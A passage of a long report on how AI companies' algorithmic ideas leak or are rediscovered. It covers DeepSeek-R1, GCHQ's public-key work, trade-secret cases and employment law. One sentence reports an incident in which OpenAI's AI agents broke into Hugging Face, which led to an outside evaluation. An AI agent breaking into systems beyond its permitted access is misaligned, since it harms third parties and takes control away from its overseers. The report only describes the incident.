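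advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. In a version of the model with no other post-training, this training raised the score on a 2024 mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%.

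The paper also described DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts to reward individual steps of the reasoning and to search through a tree of possible steps. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one or both of these methods, so the failures were useful information too. DeepSeek did not release its training data or code, but within days Hugging Face began a public project to reconstruct them.

Part of the explanation for DeepSeek's speed is known. The company had published its group-comparison method in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it didn't need OpenAI for that part. OpenAI's announcement added the news that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked at large scale and kept improving with more computation. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a broadly similar method, also in January 2025, which suggests that a competent team could work out the method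 from the announcement without inside help.

OpenAI first complained about distillation in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek has said it did not deliberately train R1 on OpenAI's reasoning, but that the web pages in its base model's training data included text from OpenAI models. This text could have improved R1's answers, but o1's full chains of thought were not available to copy.

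The 130 days are also counted from a public announcement, and OpenAI must have had the method earlier. Reuters reported on an internal reasoning project called Q* in November 2023. If o1 grew out of that project, OpenAI was at least fourteen months ahead of R1, and for much of that time it had not disclosed its direction.

### How far the followers trail

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has measured such gaps across many models. It combines benchmark results into one index and counts the months until a follower matches a leader's earlier score. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In October 2025 it had estimated an average lag of about three months for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Many of the best open-weight models were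 Chinese by then, so the difference between the two averages shows how much they depend on the period and models compared.

A lag in test scores is a poor measure of how fast ideas spread. A follower with the same ideas but fewer chips will still be behind, and one that trains on the answers of a leader's model may catch up on the tests without learning the leader's methods. The comparison also uses released models, and a company may keep its strongest model in-house for months.

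Forecasts of how soon smaller developers will catch up often assume that every improvement reaches every developer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this assumption and acknowledges that it is a simplification. If leading companies keep their improvements to themselves, smaller developers could stay behind for longer. The paper still predicts that they will catch up eventually, provided that some progress continues to be shared.

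### A secret that others found again

The history of cryptography gives a cleaner measure of how long a secret can last, because one side kept its work secret and left dated records. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removed that need. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered it first but did not make this public until December 1997.

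| Idea | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages are possible without a shared secret key | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| A working method based on large prime numbers | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |

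Nobody has produced evidence that the public researchers had heard of the British work, so they appear to have rediscovered it independently. The British work also shows that a few sentences can save years of work if they reach someone with the right background. Ellis had shown that such a system was possible, but he and his colleagues failed to find one for more than three years. Cocks, a newcomer trained in number theory, found a solution the same day he heard the problem described.

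Very few people outside government worked on cryptography in the 1970s. Thousands now work on language models, often using AI agents to run their experiments, so a similar AI secret would probably not last as long. But historians can study only secrets that were eventually revealed. If an agency found something in 1973 that nobody has found since, it may still be secret, and including it would raise the average time that secrets last.

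### Two proofs on the same day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, produced by an internal AI model, that VP ≠ VNP. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. Both multiply entries together and add up the products, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly, but the theorem shows that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Leslie Valiant posed the question in 1979.

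Two companies' solutions to a problem that had been open for 47 years appeared within four hours of each other. This is a case of extremely fast rediscovery only if neither company drew on the other's work, and the public evidence does not settle that.

The two proofs differ in their details. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum size of a calculation of the permanent of an n × n table as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) in Anthropic's proof and exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) in OpenAI's. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n, which is enough to prove the theorem, but Anthropic's is stronger. A team copying Anthropic's paper would have had little reason to finish with a weaker bound. OpenAI's proof also covers calculations that approximate the permanent to any desired accuracy, which might be related to its weaker bound. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*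 (2026), the OpenAI paper runs to 30 pages and comes with 440,000 lines of computer-checkable proof, compared with 70 pages and 73,000 lines from Anthropic. Writing and checking OpenAI's paper and proof in the 3 hours and 47 minutes between the releases would have been extremely fast, even for AI agents.

Other details suggest a common source. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, thought the techniques looked similar on a first reading. Both proofs compress the calculation in some way and finish with diagonalisation, a standard method of building an object that differs from every item on a list. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow says Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases and uses diagonalisation for one of them. Neither company used the geometric programme that specialists had pursued for two decades. The Anthropic paper also cites an OpenAI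 manuscript among its more than a hundred references. This shows some knowledge of OpenAI's work, but an open citation is hardly a sign of a leak.

The order of events is also uncertain. OpenAI's change log dates its result to 6 November, but the company has published no evidence for this. If the date is right, OpenAI had held the proof for seventeen days and may have released it because Anthropic had just published. The gap of 3 hours and 47 minutes would then measure how quickly OpenAI could publish, and the time between the discoveries would remain unknown.

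The companies evidently wrote separate proofs, but it has not been established that they worked independently, so the case can't be used to test how fast secrets are rediscovered, unlike the GCHQ case. Similar ideas could also have come from a shared background without any contact, since both models had learned from much the same mathematical literature and both companies were looking for famous problems to solve.

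### Knowledge that would not travel on paper

Other methods have been hard to pass on even after their owners published them. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had built the first one and announced it in 1970, after about two years of secrecy. Collins interviewed scientists in Britain and North America who were trying to build their own.

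No one built a working laser from written sources alone, or with help only from a go-between who had never built one. Every successful builder had been in direct contact with a laboratory that had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a staff member who moved, and some builders failed even with that help. Competition also limited what scientists shared. They answered visitors' questions but did not always volunteer information the visitors had not thought to ask for.

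The builders needed some knowledge that the experts did not know they had. In follow-up work, Collins watched a physicist who had already built a working laser struggle for a long time to build a second one. The length of certain electrical leads turned out to matter. Someone who closely copied a working laser could get the leads right without realising that their length was important, and so would never have mentioned it in a paper.

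This evidence comes from observing a small number of laboratories that were not randomly assigned to receive visits or papers, so the better-connected groups may also have been more skilful. Even so, the complete failure of written instructions is striking, and it contrasts with R1, where a public announcement and the existing literature were apparently enough.

One likely reason is how easily a recipient can test and copy the work. When a laser doesn't fire, the failure gives few clues about which of many physical details is wrong. A training program runs on standard chips, logs its errors and can be copied exactly. The agents in PaperBench still fell well short of a full reproduction, so some of the same difficulty remains in software. It is probably greatest in the largest training runs, which few people have managed and which are too expensive to repeat until they work. For those runs,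 a rival may learn more by hiring one experienced engineer than by obtaining the documents.

### Staff who change employer

In *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility* (2012), Stoyanov and Zubanov used Danish records to study what happens when workers take their knowledge to another manufacturing firm. Firms that hired from more productive firms became more productive the following year, by 0.35% for an average firm. The effect is small, but it covers all kinds of staff. A researcher who knows how to carry out a frontier training run is a much more valuable recruit than an average worker, so the figure is a poor guide to the value of hiring one.

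Many firms try to slow the spread of ideas with non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a rival for some time after they leave. American states differ in whether their courts enforce these agreements, and some have changed their rules, so economists can study the effects of enforcement in something close to an experiment.

Michigan began enforcing non-compete agreements in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to see when inventors changed employer. They compared the change in Michigan with the change in states that still did not enforce the agreements. Job moves by Michigan inventors fell by about 8% relative to those in the other states, and by roughly twice as much among inventors with narrow or firm-specific skills.

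Hawaii banned non-compete agreements for technology workers in 2015. Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Locked In?*, found that job moves then rose by 11% and the pay of new recruits by 4%. California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has long refused to enforce non-competes. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, compared college-educated men in the computer industry across American cities and found that those in Silicon Valley changed employer about 40% more often than the average. Mobility in the industry was also higher elsewhere in California, which is consistent with the law being a cause, but other differences between the places could also explain it.

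Even the larger effect from changes in the law would not prevent most moves. If ten researchers would have left for rivals in a year, an 8% reduction would stop fewer than one of them from leaving, and a 16% reduction fewer than two. Any of the others could take the same secret with them. For a short idea known to many people, such agreements are more likely to delay a leak than to prevent it. Delay has some value if the idea will soon be out of date, and more if the leaver has tacit skill that only a few people share.

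Non-competes also reduce innovation. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined every change in state enforcement between 1991 and 2014. A typical tightening reduced the number of patents, weighted by later citations, by 16 to 19% over the following decade. Publicly traded firms invested more when their staff found it harder to leave, as supporters of the agreements would expect, but still produced less innovation. Patents are an imperfect measure, because a firm that can keep its staff may prefer to keep an invention secret. But the researchers also found innovation losses in other states, which are harder to explain by a switch to secrecy.

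These studies measure job moves, wages, patents and productivity. None of them documents a secret passing from one firm to another. The new employer benefits whether a recruit brings confidential methods, general skill or simply more ability.

### Telling leakage from rediscovery

The same problem affects nearly all evidence from observation. How much a match with a rival's method proves depends on how likely the rival was to have the idea anyway. If a leak would certainly have given the rival the idea, then

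odds of a leak after seeing the match = odds before × 1/r

where r is the chance that the rival would have found the idea by then without help. Suppose an organisation starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that something leaked. If half of all capable rivals would have found the idea by now, the match raises that to 18%. If only one in twenty would have, it rises to 69%. Good ideas on popular problems have a high r, which makes them the hardest to trace.

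Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of copying than shared good ideas. If a rival's program contains the same unnecessary step or the same mistake, the rival is very unlikely to have arrived at it independently, because two groups would have no reason to make the same choice. Dated notebooks and change histories also help if someone outside the organisation can confirm the dates. However, outsiders rarely get access to these records, and the organisations involved have a stake in the conclusion.

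Leaks and independent discovery sometimes overlap. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, TNW reports that OpenAI denied its researchers or agents had seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Altman has acknowledged OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. On that account, OpenAI found its own proof, but a leak had led it to the problem. The company also said it could not completely rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely.

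Ideas can now also spread through AI assistants, which did not exist when GCHQ kept its secret. *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* describes two papers on unclonable encryption, a quantum method of making messages that nobody can copy. Separate groups released the papers three hours and eighteen minutes apart in 2026. Both papers started from the same open problem and credited their core ideas to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Neither group needed to learn anything from the other. If two AI laboratories put the same question to the same assistant, they may get the same method at about the same time, so a technique that one of them found this way could stay secret only very briefly, even if its staff never leak it.

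## Leaks at AI companies and what the law can do about them

Most of what outsiders know about leaks at AI companies comes from trials, lawsuits and firings that reached the press. A jury has confirmed one theft. Most of the other cases rest on disputed accusations, and the evidence is weaker for information shared in conversation than for copied files.

### Google's chip designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal cloud account. The pages described the design of Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a network card for fast communication between them. During the same period,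 Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then began founding his own, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google's monitoring missed these uploads. According to the indictment of March 2024, Ding pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDF files before uploading them. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, and Ding told its investigator that he wanted a record of his own work. Google found the earlier uploads only at the end of that month, about nineteen months after he made the first copies. By then he had resigned, and Google had learned that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan.

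In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, although the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

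Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), or $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the American government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates, so Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in them. Sanctions can put pressure on companies that an American court would struggle to reach.

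The verdict establishes that Ding took the secrets, but not that Zhisuan built anything with them. Nobody can memorise two thousand technical pages, so better controls on copying could have prevented this theft, provided they covered design documents as well as code.

### xAI's source code and a recruitment talk

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its roughly 20 initial engineers, in August 2025. According to PPC Land, xAI alleged in its complaint that Li uploaded company data to personal storage on 25 July, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. xAI also alleged that the upload contained its entire source code and that Li had admitted taking it. The company said it discovered the upload in August while reviewing its security logs.

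Judge Rita Lin quickly granted a temporary order. Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reports that it barred Li from any role at OpenAI connected with generative AI and from communicating with the company about the technology. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer. Li's lawyer worried that complying with parts of the order might incriminate his client in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

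xAI had less success against OpenAI itself. It sued in September 2025, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, two of whom had allegedly taken source code while talking to the same recruiter. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did and nothing that OpenAI did. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026) reports. xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) gives her reason: a company should investigate before it sues.

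xAI's second attempt concerned something closer to a conversation. Li had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him, and xAI argued that he had disclosed its secrets there. On 15 June 2026 Lin ruled that xAI had not shown this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She also treated questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring. If such questions counted as encouraging theft, she reasoned, any employer who asked about an applicant's earlier work could be liable. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds that xAI may not amend its complaint again.

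Lin ruled only on whether xAI had alleged enough for the case to go ahead. She did not decide whether anything leaked, or whether Li took trade secrets, which is the subject of xAI's separate suit against him. If the allegations about the upload are true, a block on large transfers to personal accounts would have kept the code inside the company, but it would not have stopped the presentation. Engineers who change jobs routinely explain to interviewers what they built and why it worked, and an interviewer can learn a method from the answer without asking for a secret.

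### Messages on an OpenAI staff forum

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The New York Times revealed the incident in July 2024, citing two unnamed people. According to its report, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI told its staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed its board. It did not tell the public or the FBI, reportedly because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. How the company noticed the intrusion is not public, and no court has examined it.

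In this case the code apparently stayed protected, but ideas leaked anyway. Outsiders cannot judge how valuable the material the intruder read was. A staff forum may contain little more than gossip about a coming product, but it may also contain details of which methods worked and why others failed. Engineers share such details because they save colleagues time.

### What OpenAI staff told outsiders

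The forum incident is also part of a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the company's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

By his account, he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep its main algorithmic secrets from foreign spies, and shared it with some board members after a serious security incident. The company's HR department gave him a warning. The alleged leak was a separate document of his own ideas about safety and security on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster and then sent the document to three outside researchers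 for comment, which he described as normal practice at the time. When he asked what in it was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. She said the company disagreed with his description of its security and had dealt with the incident before he joined. OpenAI has not published the document, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained anything a competitor could use.

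A similar dispute followed in October 2026, when OpenAI parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three researchers from teams that work on safety. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation (reported in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

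The three replied with a joint letter and separate posts, and their accounts differ from each other as well as from OpenAI's:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI risks. OpenAI had asked METR to examine an incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. He says that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR.
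- Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.
- Wang says the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work, she says, and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it did not do.

OpenAI responded in a statement to NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond the work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo it released, OpenAI added that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It has not disclosed what information was involved. A month before the dismissals, The Information had published an article about a "secret technique"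 behind OpenAI's Astra model. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three also deny leaking their concerns about monitoring that model to the publication.

Aschenbrenner's and Korbak's disputes with OpenAI are mainly about what they were permitted to share, not about code. Aschenbrenner agrees that he sent the document, and Korbak agrees that he talked to METR, which was his job. A written list of what Korbak could discuss with METR, agreed at the start, would have made both sides' claims much easier to check. If Wang's account is right, access that expired automatically would have prevented the problem in her case.

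### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In the Navier–Stokes dispute, Live Science reported in September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster complains that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work but admits that rumours prompted its own effort. Nobody has identified a document that was passed on.

Each side would need evidence that is hard for it to get. Buckmaster cannot know what OpenAI's researchers heard, or from whom. OpenAI can publish the instructions it gave its agents, which might show that nobody typed in the method. But the instructions could not rule out that the person who chose the problem, or decided which approach should get more computing power, had heard something useful. A mathematician who heard only "It blows up, and a model found it" would know which of two opposite answers to look for.

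Ideas may also leak through the models themselves. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool. The company says that his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model, but it has not fully ruled out that de-identified usage data did. Even with full access to the training data, an investigator would find it hard to show that one conversation among billions of pages had supplied a particular step in a proof. An independent examiner with the agents' logs and the list of training data could still narrow the possibilities.

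A court might not help the pair even if the facts were clear. They could sue over a trade secret only if their method had economic value because it was secret, but mathematicians usually intend to publish their results and want credit for them. Someone who repeats a rumour also does not break trade secret law unless they know, or have reason to know, that it came from a breach of confidence. Protecting code would not have stopped an idea from spreading by rumour.

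### What counts as a trade secret

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret in the United States can cover all forms of scientific, technical and business information, including methods and techniques, "whether tangible or intangible". The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. California's statute is similar.

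An algorithmic insight can easily meet this definition. The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, though short, would probably have qualified before its publication if a company had restricted who knew it. Failed experiments can qualify too, although a narrow definition of an insight leaves them out. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, gives the example of long and expensive research which proves that a process will not work.

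A trade secret does not give a company a monopoly on the idea. A rival breaks the law by acquiring the secret through improper means, such as theft, bribery or persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy, or by using or disclosing it knowing it came from such a breach. The federal act expressly allows reverse engineering and independent derivation. If a second laboratory finds the same method and publishes it, the first laboratory loses its secret and has no claim against anyone. A patent would protect the method against independent inventors, but the company would have to publish the method to get one.

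The burden of proof could also easily decide a trade secret case over a method that several laboratories might have found from published papers. In 2026 a federal appeals court overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies against XP Power. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered.

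### Files, memory and general skill

Memorising a secret does not make it lawful to use. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the law protects memorised secrets in the same way as written ones. The case concerned salespeople who had left an insurance agency and used client information from memory.

Employees who leave may take their general skill and knowledge with them. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 gives no grounds for limiting employees' use of experience and skills "honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment". The English Court of Appeal drew a similar line in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986). A sales manager had left a company that sold chickens from refrigerated vans, started a rival and used what he knew about its customers, prices and delivery routes. The court held that after employment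 ends, an employee's implied duty of confidence covers only trade secrets and equally sensitive information, which did not include his knowledge of the routes and prices. Among other things, it considered whether the employer had made clear that the information was confidential, and whether the information could be separated from what the employee was free to use.

Separating general skill from trade secrets is difficult in AI research. Knowing how to diagnose an unstable training run is general skill, while the exact settings that stabilised one company's largest model are probably a secret. A researcher's sense of which methods are worth trying falls somewhere between, because it grew partly from confidential experiments that the researcher can't forget. A rule that barred researchers from using any of this knowledge for a new employer would keep experienced people out of their own profession.

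Files are also much easier to use as evidence than what someone remembers. The prosecutors in Ding's case could show the jury the documents and when he uploaded them, and argue that no honest employee would have done so. A judge can also order someone to return or delete a file, and the order against Li kept him away from OpenAI until xAI could confirm that its information had been deleted. If the person only remembers the information, a judge can do no more than forbid them to use it, and it is hard to check whether they obey.

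### Limits on joining a rival

Employees who leave a company take their knowledge with them, so the company may try to stop them from joining a competitor. California law makes this almost impossible to do by contract. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business", with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the state has applied the ban to agreements signed elsewhere and made it unlawful for employers to include such terms. Judging by the Michigan study, even valid non-compete agreements stop only a small share of moves.

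Some courts have reached a similar result without such an agreement, through the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a manager who knew PepsiCo's sports drink plans, accepted a job at Quaker, which owned the rival Gatorade. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. A federal appeals court agreed with PepsiCo that he could hardly do the new job without relying on what he knew, and upheld an order that kept him from starting for about five months.

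California's courts reject this doctrine. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* traces the position to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), which reasoned that the doctrine would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete after the fact. Under the federal act, a judge who places conditions on someone's new job must base them on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "and not merely on the information the person knows".

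xAI could keep Li out of a job in California because it alleged breaches of the confidentiality agreement Li had signed in February 2024 and had evidence of copied files (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). An engineer who had memorised the same code and taken no files would have been much harder to stop.

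xAI's early victory over Li also weakened its later case against OpenAI. As Beck Reed Riden points out, Li never started work at OpenAI, so xAI had no basis for arguing that OpenAI had used whatever he took.

British employers can also put an employee who resigns on garden leave. The employee stays employed on full pay during the notice period but does no work, loses access to the company's systems and may not start another job. The employer normally needs a contract clause that allows this. In *William Hill v Tucker* (1998), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce six months of garden leave against a specialist betting dealer, because his contract had no such clause and his skills needed practice. British courts will also enforce a non-compete clause after the employment ends, if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest such as trade secrets.

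Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was using restrictions of six months for some AI staff and a year for some senior ones. That is long compared with the shelf life of many methods. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, then after six months it has fallen by

1 − 2^(−6/8) ≈ 40%

and after a year by about 65%. A specific trick may be worthless by the time the researcher starts the new job. Tacit skill lasts longer, though it too may decay if the person cannot practise. Garden leave is expensive, since the employer pays a full salary for no work, and it mainly buys delay. Nothing prevents the employee from talking to friends in the meantime except the duty of confidence that applied all along.

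### What a non-disclosure agreement can and cannot do

A non-disclosure agreement is a promise not to reveal or misuse confidential information. If someone breaks it, the company can sue for breach of contract. The agreement also makes a trade secret case easier, because it is evidence that the company took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it shows that the employee knew of the duty. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, recommends that AI companies define in these agreements what is confidential, require sworn statements from people who leave, and ask recruits to certify that they have brought nothing from a former employer. That certification also gives the hiring company evidence that it did not invite a theft. The three are lawyers who advise such companies, and they offer no data on how many leaks these steps prevent.

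A confidentiality agreement cannot make public knowledge secret again or turn general skill into company property, and a court may void one that is too broad. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court held a trading firm's confidentiality terms void because they covered practically anything "usable in" or related to its business. An analyst bound by them would have found it nearly impossible to work in his field again, so the court treated them as a disguised non-compete. An AI company that declares everything its researchers learn confidential runs the same risk.

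Confidentiality agreements also cannot prevent every disclosure about danger or wrongdoing. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employer that doesn't mention this immunity in an employee's confidentiality agreement loses the right to extra damages and legal fees from that employee under the act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from using contracts to stop safety staff from reporting certain catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to a responsible person in the company. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would prevent a legally protected disclosure.

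These protections depend on who receives the information. The law treats reporting a danger to California's attorney general very differently from describing it to a journalist or an outside research group. An employee who gives METR more information than the company has authorised could therefore have the same motive as a whistleblower but not the same protection.

An agreement also binds only the people who sign it. A rival that overhears a secret at a party has promised nothing, although it may still be liable if it knows the speaker was breaking a confidence. Since a court usually acts after the disclosure, it can award money or forbid further use but can't make the information secret again. The threat of a lawsuit probably deters some deliberate leaks, but it has much less effect on a person who doesn't realise that a remark is sensitive.

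### Proving that a rival used the secret

A company that can prove copying may still fail to prove use. Beck Reed Riden describes *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), in which a former chief executive of WeRide, a self-driving car company, had allegedly copied its code and started a competitor. The competitor showed advanced driving abilities only ten weeks after another executive had left WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The competitor had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, where WeRide's code would need it to be. The court found this evidence strong enough for a preliminary order. In an earlier case about design software, the evidence included bugs from the original that also appeared in the suspect product.

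Such inferences are weaker for language models. Many laboratories improve quickly at the same time, and a competent rival may follow fast without inside help, as DeepSeek-R1 suggests. Outsiders can't see a competitor's training code, and a stolen method that saved computation may be undetectable in the finished model. Court-ordered disclosure could reveal internal records, but a plaintiff has to present a plausible case first, and xAI never did.

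Companies still sue. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute this to fierce competition for engineers and the scarcity of other legal protection for AI technology. A suit can also be useful even if the company doesn't ultimately win. Within weeks, xAI's case against Li had stopped him from joining OpenAI, and it may also deter other employees who are thinking of leaving.

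### Why copied files dominate the known cases

The public cases differ in what kind of trace the alleged leak left.

| Case | What allegedly left | Trace | Would protecting code have prevented it? | Established in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Design documents and software details | Uploads to a personal account | Partly, if the controls covered documents | Theft of trade secrets, under appeal |
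| Li | Source code | Upload to personal storage | Probably | Temporary order only |
| Li's recruitment talk | Descriptions of past work | A presentation | No | xAI's claim failed |
| OpenAI forum | Staff messages | An intrusion into a messaging system | No | Nothing |
| Aschenbrenner | A document of ideas and plans | The document itself | No | Nothing |
| Three OpenAI researchers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unlikely, on what is known | Nothing |
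| Navier–Stokes | A method, or news of a success | None made public | No | Nothing |

Copying a file creates a record of who did it, when and to which account. A conversation over dinner usually creates none, and both people have a reason to keep quiet. The known cases therefore overstate the share of leaks that involve copied files. Suppose F leaks happen through files and each has a chance f of becoming known, while C leaks happen through conversation and each has a chance c. Then

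share of known leaks that involve files = F·f / (F·f + C·c)

Suppose 10 out of 100 leaks involve files and the other 90 happen in conversation. If half of the file leaks and 2% of the conversational leaks come to light, the public learns of five file leaks and about two conversational ones. Files then make up 74% of known leaks but 10% of all leaks. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the actual ones. The bias towards file leaks does not prove that conversational leaks are common, since a company whose staff never talk would produce much the same public record.

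Other factors also affect which cases become public. A company may prefer to keep a leak quiet, as OpenAI did with the forum intrusion for more than a year. Prosecutors and private lawyers favour cases with documents to show a jury. Careless thieves are easier to catch than careful ones, and the judge's description of Ding suggests he was not a professional. Dismissals become news mainly when the people dismissed dispute them publicly, so an employee who sold a secret and left quietly might never appear in the record.

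Companies could correct some of this by pooling what they know. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked sharing threat information and incident reports second in importance among measures to improve AI security. Such a system would cover the intrusions and file thefts that companies now keep to themselves. It would help less with leaks through conversation, which companies seldom detect.

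## What security experts say it takes to protect ideas

Too few leaks of ideas become public to show which defences work, so researchers have turned to people who protect secrets for a living. The most thorough result is the RAND study of algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published on 20 July 2026. They describe what a company would probably need to do to keep an idea from a given class of attacker, and leave the company to decide which ideas justify the effort.

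### How RAND gathered its evidence

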